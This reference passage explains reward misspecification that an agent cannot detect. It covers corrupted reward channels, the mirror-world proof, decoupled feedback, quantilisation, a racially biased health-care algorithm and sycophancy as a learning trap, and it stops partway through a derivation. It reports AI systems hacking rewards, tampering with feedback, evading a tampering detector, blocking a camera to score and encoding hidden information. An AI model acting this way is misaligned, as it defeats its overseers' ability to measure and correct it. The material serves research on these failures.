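# Reward misspecification that an agent cannot detect from its own observations

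## What it means for an agent to be wrong about reward and unable to tell

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward that guides an agent's choices and how good or bad the outcomes actually are. Researchers use the term mainly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. People often notice the mismatch quickly because the agent does something absurd. The problem is harder when the agent's own observations never reveal the mismatch, and its predictions keep coming true while its choices keep doing harm. Researchers have studied this in formal models, in experiments with people and in tests of current AI systems.

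### Agents, regret and belief

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a household robot or a person at work. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and the agent tries to make its total reward as large as possible. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a function from the agent's whole history (the states it has visited, the rewards it has observed and the actions it has taken) to its next action.

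Everitt and colleagues give every state two such numbers, a true reward and an observed one, which may differ. In a boat-racing game that they take from Amodei and Clark, the program earned a high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, while it lost every race. Regret measures the damage. It is how much less true reward a policy π collects than the best available policy would:

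regret(π) = max over π′ of G(π′) − G(π)

Here G(π) is the expected total true reward from following π. In another of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1 per step and the robot stands there for ten steps, so it observes a total reward of 10. If standing in the shower is really worth nothing and cleaning would have earned 0.8 per step, the robot's regret is 8, but nothing in its own log shows this.

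Many agents in this literature update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such an agent starts with a list of hypotheses, called its hypothesis class, and assigns each a probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose two hypotheses each start at 1/2, and the agent observes something that had probability 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3.

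The same arithmetic limits learning. If each possible observation is as likely under one hypothesis as under another, no amount of data will change the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities. A hypothesis missing from the list has probability zero and stays at zero, even if it is true.

### True reward, represented reward and action representation

The true reward is the standard by which outcomes are good or bad, usually what the designers or users want. The represented reward is what the agent takes the reward to be. It may be a stored formula, a belief spread over several hypotheses, or a reward model, which developers train on human judgements and then use as the reward in training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences.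 "Misspecified" also covers the case where the true reward lies outside the hypothesis class.

An agent can also be wrong about its own actions. PlaNet, a planning program that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, has separate learned components for estimating the current state of the world, predicting the next state from the current state and an action, and predicting the reward of a state. To choose an action, the program generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the predicted rewards. The component that predicts the next state contains the agent's action representation, its model of what its own actions are and what they cause. A delivery robot might correctly represent broken parcels as bad and still crush them because its model of its own grip is wrong.

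Fixing an agent's reward component does not fix its predictions of consequences, or vice versa. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward component is biased, predicting consequences better can make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Calibration, and a health-care algorithm that had it

People usually take accurate predictions as evidence that a model is sound. Calibration makes this precise. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it should rain on seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast. A score that predicts an amount is calibrated if the average outcome at each level of the score matches the prediction. Calibration is specific to the quantity predicted, so a model can be calibrated for one quantity and badly wrong about another that matters more.

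A case from American medicine shows how large the difference can be. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this class scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used scores, inputs and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

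The test that Obermeyer and colleagues applied was a form of calibration across groups:

E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

Patients with the same risk score R should have the same average outcome Y, whichever group they belong to. The meaning of this condition depends on which outcome is used as Y.

| Outcome at the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
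| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score differed by less than 5% in cost, but the Black patients were about a quarter sicker. This happened because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending. Spending seemed a reasonable stand-in for illness, since sicker people generally cost more and the programme existed partly to save money. But among patients with equal numbers of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers to getting care and to the way patients and the health system deal with each other, including mistrust and bias. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to understate Black patients' illness, even though the developers had left race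 out of the inputs. In a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ordinary accuracy tests would have given little warning. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data with different targets and compared the top 3% of patients under each. The group picked by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for the group picked by a model of chronic conditions, the largest gap in accuracy they found. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the cost model's group and 26.7% of the other. Doctors also corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% expected from a random draw at the same scores, a difference well within chance.

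The maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758, and they began work on a better predictor for a later version. Meanwhile, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, and called on it to stop using the tool or produce evidence against the study. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company had responded that the study validated the model as "highly predictive of cost", which was true and undisputed, and that doctors' knowledge of their patients was also meant to count.

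In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination through clinical decision tools, with compliance due by May 2025 (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025). The Code of Federal Regulations section *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also requires health organisations to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and similar traits. This duty would have covered Optum's algorithm because it used age and sex, but race was not an input and the fault lay in the target. A court struck down other parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but the provision on decision tools is not on the official list of those parts and remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). In July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. That change applies only to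 Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

### Three ways for an error to stay hidden

The hospital's own records could have exposed the algorithm's error at any time. Other errors stay hidden because the records needed to expose them do not exist or could not exist. The names below for these situations are specific to this reference.

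In a no-trace error, the agent's data would be the same whether or not the error existed. For example, the robot that observes full reward in the shower and less for baking cakes would get the same readings whether the false one was for the shower or for the cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable when any kind of corruption is possible.

In an untried-option error, the agent could take an action that would reveal the error, but it never does. For example, a farmer who believes that crops fail without a certain pesticide sprays every field every year. Each harvest comes in as he predicted, and he never has an unsprayed field for comparison.

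In an unused-evidence error, the data conflict with the agent's model, but the agent does not test for the conflict or cannot represent the alternative. The health-care algorithm is an example, since the insurance claims it took in already contained diagnosis codes. Another is a program that can fit only straight lines, which will report the best straight line even when the data plainly curve.

Which label fits depends on what counts as the agent's data. An auditor with only scores and bills could not detect the health-care error, but one who also had the diagnoses could find it with a single comparison. The labels matter because the remedies differ. The farmer could leave one field unsprayed, and the line-fitting program needs a wider hypothesis class, but no experiment the robot runs will help as long as it learns about reward only through the suspect sensor.

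This also limits self-monitoring, meaning any check that an agent runs on itself with its own data, model or judgement. Self-monitoring can expose an unused-evidence error if it tests the right quantity. The agent needs an external check to detect a no-trace error. An external check provides information about the true reward that does not pass through the faulty representation, as when an engineer inspects the robot's sensor.

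### Whether a wrong reward is only a different goal

One could argue that an agent with the wrong reward has made no mistake, because it is pursuing a different goal and doing so well. Some behaviour fits this description. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. There were more boxes than keys in training. When the test had more keys than boxes, the program kept collecting keys, even though it could not use most of them. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal other than the intended one. It seems to add nothing to say that the program was also mistaken about the value of keys.

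The objection holds for some agents and fails for others, and a pair of definitions in Everitt and colleagues marks the boundary. Both agents have the same beliefs, a probability b(μ) for each environment μ they might be in. They differ in what they maximise:

- the agent that seeks true reward picks the policy π with the largest Σ b(μ) Ġ(μ, π)
- the agent that seeks observed reward picks the policy π with the largest Σ b(μ) Ĝ(μ, π)

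Ġ is the expected total of true reward, and Ĝ is the expected total of observed reward. An agent that seeks true reward treats the signal as evidence of that reward, while an agent that seeks observed reward treats the signal itself as the aim. If someone told the robot in the shower that water had short-circuited its sensor, its response would depend on which reward it sought. It would step out and look for something useful to do if it sought true reward, but it would stay if it sought observed reward, since the reading would be as high as ever.

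"Cannot detect" therefore has two meanings. An agent that treats its signal as evidence has beliefs about the true reward. Those beliefs can be false, and the error goes undetected if the agent's data never correct them. An agent that simply pursues the signal is not wrong about its goal, and to that extent the objection is right. For this agent, "cannot detect" means that the gap between signal and true reward does not affect its choices. It treats no observation as a failure, and even a full description of the gap would not change what it does. The designers made the mistake, and they too will miss it if they rely on the agent's score to reveal problems. Similarly, the health-care algorithm had no goal of its own, and it was the people using it who falsely believed that equal scores meant equal need.

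Even an agent that only pursues its signal can have a false action representation, which is a mistake by any standard. With trained neural networks, it is often unclear which description applies. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far networks without separate planning components have internal goals at all. Both kinds of undetected error differ from what they call situationally-aware reward hacking, in which a policy knowingly exploits a flaw in the reward where it predicts that nobody will notice.

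## A corrupted reward signal and the no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues built a formal model of faults like the one in the shower robot's sensor. They proved that if the fault could take any form, no agent can guarantee a good result, however much data it gathers. They then looked for assumptions and extra information that would let an agent recover.

### A world with two reward functions

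The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function and call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process:

μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

S is the set of states, A the set of actions and R the set of possible reward values, all between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s. Ṙ is the true reward function. C is the corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there:

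R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1. Wherever the sensor works, C_s returns the true reward unchanged.

Corruption is harder to deal with than ordinary noise. If a sensor errs upwards as often as downwards, the agent can average many readings and get close to the truth. The shower reading is 1 every time, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

The agent always knows which state it is in, but it does not know T, Ṙ or C, only that its world belongs to a class M of possible worlds. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, its largest regret in any world in M.

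### The mirror-world proof

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, with reward values evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The no-free-lunch theorem then says that for every policy π,

Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ × max over π′ of Reg(M, π′)

In words, even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror world μ⁻. The mirror world has the same states, actions and transitions, but different reward and corruption functions:

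Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The mirror world changes the true reward from Ṙ(s) to 1 − Ṙ(s), which swaps good and bad states. The new corruption function undoes this change before applying the old corruption, so the observed reward stays the same: C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). The mirror world belongs to the class because the class contains all such reward and corruption functions.

A policy can respond only to what the agent observes. Both worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so a given policy visits the same states equally often in both. At every step the two true rewards add up to 1. Over t steps, therefore,

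Ġ(μ, π) + Ġ(μ⁻, π) = t

where Ġ is the expected total of true reward.

Now let H be the highest total that any policy can earn in μ, and L the lowest. The policy that does worst in μ does best in the mirror world, where it earns t − L. The regret of π is H − Ġ(μ, π) in the original world and (t − L) − Ġ(μ⁻, π) in the mirror world. When these are added, the two Ġ terms come to t and cancel the other t, which leaves

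regret in μ + regret in μ⁻ = H − L

The regrets of π in the two worlds add up to H − L, so one of them must be at least (H − L)/2. H − L is also the largest regret any policy can have in μ. Applying the argument to the world where H − L is largest gives the theorem.

### The shower and the kitchen

Suppose that at each of ten steps the robot can either stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake cakes in the kitchen, where it observes 0.8. In the original world, the true reward is 0 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. In the mirror world, it is 1 in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen.

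| Policy | Observed total | True total, original world | True total, mirror world | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps in the shower | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Ten steps in the kitchen | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Five steps in each | 9 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Each policy's true totals in the two worlds add up to 10. The best possible total is 8 in the original world and 10 in the mirror world, so always choosing one room risks a regret of 8. Splitting the time guarantees a regret of 4, which is half as much, and no policy can guarantee less across the two worlds.

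With more rooms, the robot's worst case is worse than the theorem's factor of two suggests. Suppose there are ten rooms, the robot can enter any of them at each step, and the sensor's readings are unrelated to the true rewards. Whatever policy the robot follows, it spends on average at most a tenth of its time in at least one room. The class includes a world where that room is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so the robot's regret in that world is at least 0.9 per step. A robot that ignores its sensor and divides its time equally among the ten rooms never has an average regret above 0.9 per step.

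### Which assumptions rule out the mirror world

In the mirror world, the sensor reports one minus the true reward wherever the original sensor works, so nearly every state is corrupt. An engineer would dismiss this fault as implausible in a household robot. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since observed reward has no connection to true reward if every corruption is possible. The theorem is still useful in practice because it shows that anyone who expects an agent to learn from a reward signal must assume something about how the signal can fail.

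Their own assumption is that designers may guarantee that some states are safe, meaning that the readings there are correct, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. If the robot knows that the kitchen is safe, then the kitchen is worth 0.8, while the shower could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Ten steps in the kitchen now risk a regret of at most 2, whereas ten steps in the shower still risk 8.

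Everitt and colleagues point out that all their motivating examples break the assumption that observed reward is always close to true reward. In the shower example, the error spans the whole reward scale. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) instead assumes that corruption is "spiky" relative to some measure of distance between states, so that a false reading stands out from those of similar states.

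Another approach assumes a limit on how many individual readings are false. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary corrupts some of the reward samples. If most samples for each state-action pair are correct, and the correct ones carry no noise, the median of all samples for a pair is its true reward. This would work for a sensor that fails occasionally, but not in the shower, where every sample is false.

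### Bayesian agents that allow for corruption

Limiting corruption does not make an agent safe by itself. Everitt and colleagues also studied what happens when the environment is easy in three further ways:

- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High true rewards are common: for any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them must therefore be worth 1/2 or more.

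For both of their Bayesian agents, the one that seeks observed reward and the one that seeks true reward, they constructed a class of worlds that meets every assumption, yet where the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches

1 − 1/|S_risky|

Here |S_risky| is the number of risky states, and the construction needs at least two corrupt ones. An agent can lose at most 1 per step.

For example, suppose ten rooms have reward readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent knows that at most two rooms are corrupt. After visiting every room, it settles in the one it believes is best, say the room that reads 1.0. In one possible world, that room is really worth 0.1, and the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1.0. Only two rooms are corrupt, and high rewards are as common as they would be if all ten readings were correct. The agent's observations are also the same as in that case, so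 it stays in the room it chose and loses 0.9 per step forever. With a thousand rooms, the loss would be 0.999 per step, even though only 0.2% of the rooms were corrupt.

The assumptions limit how many readings are false, but the agent still cannot tell which ones. Safe rooms do not help in this construction because each gives only the minimum reward. The agent that seeks true reward avoids the problem only if its beliefs do not rank one option above all others, which happens only for some very even starting beliefs.

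This is a worst-case result, and how much it matters depends on where the corrupt states are. If two of the ten rooms were corrupted at random, the agent's favourite would be corrupt only a fifth of the time. Everitt and colleagues reply that in their examples, such as the shower and the boat race, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers. This reply works well for an agent that seeks the highest reading, since a fault that inflates readings will attract it. It is weaker for an agent that assumes very high readings may be corrupt, because that agent fails only in worlds where its assumptions about corruption happen to be wrong. The theorem shows that such an agent has no guarantee of doing well, but not that it will usually fail.

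### Learning about a state from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent can learn about one state while it is in another. In state s, it receives a pair ⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩, which contains a state s′ and a report of the reward for s′. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

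Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent receives the same report from both states, that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The report must be true, because if it were false, both states would be corrupt. An ordinary learner would see only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, so the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

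Suppose at most q states give false reports of reward. An agent that can reach every state can then learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, true reports are always the majority. The regret per step of a Bayesian agent that seeks true reward then falls towards zero. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so the condition holds only when no state is corrupt.

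Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories about human life and careful human evaluations that the agent receives in a safe laboratory could both meet the condition. They are less hopeful about learning from a supervisor's actions, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states and can fit more than one account of what the supervisor wants.

The majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. This is plausible for a sensor that fails when wet. But a supervisor who is wrong about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so the majority answer will also be wrong. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward, from a measurement that works as designed but captures the goal badly. The proposed remedy for wireheading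 is to build agents that cannot control their reward signals, while the second problem requires a better measurement.

### Experiments with decoupled feedback

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training method. A supervisor scores how desirable an action is, including its long-term effects. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. The method's guarantee against tampering incentives holds only if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action.

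Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 100 to whatever score comes in. In ordinary training, pressing scores 100 and working scores 1, so the agent learns to press. Now suppose the agent tosses one coin to choose which action to take and another to choose which action to ask about. Whichever action it asks about, it presses the button half the time, so the bonus adds an average of 50 to both scores. Pressing then averages 50 and working averages 51, which keeps the correct difference of 1.

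The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
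| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent trained on secure rewards. The tampering detector did not help. It had caught an earlier agent in 98% of episodes, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment shows that decoupling can protect good approval scores from tampering, but not how to get such scores when the true rewards are unavailable.

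*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking that takes several steps. The method trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. In one test, an agent on a grid was supposed to push only one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, but the agent could use one block to hide the hole from the camera and then score with both. An agent trained to plan far ahead learned to do this. The agent trained with MONA did not, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer's estimates did not favour it.

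The method does not stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in a single step, and it gives up good plans that the overseer would not recognise as good. It also fails if the approval depends on what happens afterwards. In another test, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, and a second, fixed model made the decisions. When the researchers scored each summary by the resulting decision, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary.

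### Whether an agent uses the evidence it receives

Decoupled feedback is useful only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests this with a text version of the mirror worlds. One of two options earns a point in each round, and a reporter states every result. After round four, the reports reverse. Either the other option now earns the point or the reporter has begun to state the opposite of every result, and the text of the history is identical in both cases.

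Nik Khah then added one verified record showing a round's actual result alongside the reporter's claim. Under the rules, a reporter who starts lying lies in every later round, so one record settles the question. With the record, the agent can use its own data to detect an error that would otherwise leave no trace.

Three language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families nearly always recognised a lying reporter but were much worse at recognising an honest one. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time even when neither the payouts nor the reporter had changed. It made no mistakes on the same histories when the prompt stated the answer, so it could follow the task. Irrelevant details also affected the verdicts on honest reporters. The Qwen models were less accurate when the record covered round six instead of round five, and the Llama model's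 accuracy depended on which letter stood for "honest".

The models also often failed to act on their correct judgments. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked which of two new options would give a reward. Even when the Qwen models had correctly identified the reporter as a liar, they followed its report about the new options at least 80% of the time. These are older open models that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so stronger systems that can reason first may well do better.

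### Choosing at random among good options

When nobody can provide extra feedback, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

In the ten-room example, suppose δ is 0.55. Five rooms qualify, with readings from 0.6 to 1.0. The room with the 1.0 reading has a true reward of only 0.1, so the average true reward of the five is 0.62. The best room has a true reward of 1.0, so the expected regret is 0.38 per step, compared with 0.9 for the agent that stayed in the room with the highest reading.

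The general bound follows from the same reasoning. At most q of the qualifying states are corrupt, and at worst those are worth nothing. If N states qualify, the agent's expected true reward is at least δ(1 − q/N) per step. Because high rewards are common, N is at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the total number of states. The best choice of δ is 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

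If 2 of 2,000 states are corrupt, this comes to about 0.06. The Bayesian agents' worst-case regret in a world of that size could be 0.9995.

Random choice helps because a fault can no longer do great harm just by affecting the state the agent prefers. But the agent has to choose randomly among different sources of reward rather than among actions. If a hundred actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, an agent that picks actions at random will usually end up in the shower.

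Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. An agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile.

| Agent | True reward, one goal tile | True reward, four goal tiles |
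|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.765 |

These are averages over 100 runs, and individual runs of the quantilising agent varied widely. The formula recommends δ = 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25. That setting worked well with four goal tiles and badly with one. The grid with one goal tile had too few good tiles to meet the formula's assumption.

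In many real tasks, an agent also cannot collect reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version that chooses between policies, but its guarantee is often weak, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that someone has to supply a trusted set of options and decide how much risk to accept, and that pushing for better performance can raise the risk until the method suddenly fails. It adds that a quantilising agent has no particular reason to build the same caution into any agents it creates.

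### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem from the designer's side. Their agent knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed proxy reward, which carries only limited information about the true one. They ask how many bits of information the proxy must carry for the agent's expected true reward to reach a safe level v. Their lower bound is

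bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. ε is close to the true reward that an agent would get by maximising a reward function chosen with no information about what people want. They expect ε to be close to zero, because a very capable agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world in ways that people would hate. An agent acting without any information would do much less harm, because it would lack the competence to do more.

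With v = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A yes-or-no judgement carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million human judgements, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher. They estimate that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of these descriptions because most of the outcomes described would turn out to be unattainable.

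The bound assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. This is a strong assumption, because people generalise about what is good all the time. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version for groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. They leave other kinds of generalisation to later work.

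They also prove a more hopeful result that supports the idea behind quantilisation. Suppose the agent starts from the policies that would be best without any information, and is penalised for moving away from them. If some of these starting policies are better than others, then for any limit on the number of bits there is a proxy and a strength of optimisation that improve on the starting point. The theorem does not give a way to find that strength. A designer who tuned it by watching the proxy reward would tend to set it too high, because stronger optimisation raises the proxy reward even after the true reward has begun to fall.

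## A learner that cannot tell approval from accuracy

The robot in the shower goes wrong because its sensor gives false readings. An agent can also go wrong when every reading is true, because its choices determine which readings it gets. Suppose an assistant wants its users to approve of its answers and always finds out whether they did. If it agrees with everything they say, it learns how often they approve of agreement but not how they would react to a correction. Economists have a theory of beliefs that persist because the agent's choices never test them, and researchers have recently applied it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong.

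### Beliefs that an agent's own choices protect

In game theory, the standard idea of a stable outcome is Nash equilibrium, in which every player does what is best given correct beliefs about the others, even about situations that never come up. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) drops the requirement that beliefs be correct about those situations. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player still does what is best given their beliefs, but the beliefs only have to be correct about what happens while the players follow their strategies. Any other belief can be false, and the players won't see anything that contradicts it however often they repeat the game.

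The farmer who sprays every field is in this position, with nature as the other player. Leaving a field unsprayed would correct his belief only if he considered it possible that the pesticide does nothing.

Some agents do not have the truth among their hypotheses. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) stress that this problem differs from that of a player in a self-confirming equilibrium, who may have a good model but lack data about the options not taken. If the model excludes the truth, a false theory may be the best available explanation even of what the agent does observe.

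### The best fit when every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian learner without a true hypothesis usually ends up certain of the one closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In plain words, it is how much worse a hypothesis predicts each observation than the truth would, on average, measured in logarithms of probability. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability. For an event with true probability p, to which the hypothesis gives probability t, it is

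D(p, t) = p log(p/t) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − t))

In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a learner flips a fair coin but considers only four possible chances of heads, 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, the next best. Each flip therefore adds 0.067 on average to the log odds of 0.6 against 0.3, and over a hundred flips the odds typically grow about 800-fold. The learner becomes certain of the false conclusion that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

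A coin behaves the same way whatever the learner does, but many agents influence their own data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the theory to these agents. For a single agent, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour together with a belief that meets two conditions:

- Every action the agent uses is best given its belief.
- The belief gives weight only to the hypotheses with the lowest divergence from the truth, averaged over the agent's actions in proportion to how often it uses them.

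Esponda and Pouzo proved that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into an equilibrium of this kind, but it may never settle down.

In one of their examples, a buyer posts a price and trades with any seller who values the item at less than that. The buyer wrongly thinks that quality has nothing to do with price. Suppose the items are used cars, sellers' valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $12,000, and every car is worth $6,000 more to the buyer than to its seller. At a price of $4,000, a third of sellers accept. Their cars are worth $8,000 to the buyer on average, so the buyer gains $4,000 per car, or $1,333 per seller approached.

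The buyer considers offering $6,000, which half of sellers would accept. It assumes the average car would still be worth $8,000, which would make the gain only $1,000 per seller, so it stays at $4,000. But the higher price would attract better cars, worth $9,000 on average, and the gain would be $1,500. This is an untried-option error. The buyer's forecasts about the $4,000 price are all correct, so they don't reveal the mistake, but a few offers at $6,000 would show that quality rises with price.

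Even an agent that tries every option may not learn the truth. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a student performs, an instructor praises or criticises, and the student performs again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the instructor's words have no effect. But she believes that, apart from chance, the second performance equals the first plus some effect of what she said. She mostly criticises bad performances and praises good ones. Since the next performance is usually better after a bad one and worse after a good one, the belief that best fits her observations is that criticism helps and praise harms.

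The instructor also loses reputation when she criticises good work or praises bad work, and the loss grows with the performance's distance from the average. If the loss is twice that distance, in equilibrium she criticises everything up to about 0.88 standard deviations above average, or 81% of all performances. If she understood that her words had no effect, she would criticise only the half below average. She regularly uses both praise and criticism, and her records contain evidence against her model. Very bad performances are followed by larger improvements than slightly bad ones, but her model predicts the same improvement for both. This is an unused-evidence error, because none of her hypotheses allows for this pattern.

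### One number for two questions

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people prefer, or that a reward model predicts they would prefer. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, represent a model in this kind of training as an agent with two possible responses to a user who says something false. It can agree, or it can be honest and correct the user. The user then approves or does not, and the agent wants approval. Its picture of users has a single parameter, t:

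- The probability that a user approves of agreement is t.
- The probability that a user approves of honesty is 1 − t.

The agent can believe that users like agreement and dislike honesty, or the reverse, but not that they usually approve of both. Xu and colleagues intend this as a simple picture of a learner that puts agreement and correctness on one scale of "what people like". They apply the same mathematics to hallucination, replacing agreement with fluent falsehoods and honesty with accurate but less polished answers.

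Suppose that users approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 90% of honest ones, so honest answers are both more accurate and more popular. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, which t = 0.6 fits exactly. With t = 0.6, the agent also expects only 40% approval for honest answers, so it continues to agree. Its forecast of its own approval rate is perfectly calibrated, but it gets on average 0.3 fewer approvals per answer than it would by being honest.

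Now suppose the agent gives honest answers some of the time. Under its model, an approved agreement and a rejected correction are equally strong evidence for a high t. The best-fitting t is therefore the share of all answers that turn out in one of these two ways. If a fraction s of answers are agreements, then

t = 0.6s + 0.1(1 − s)

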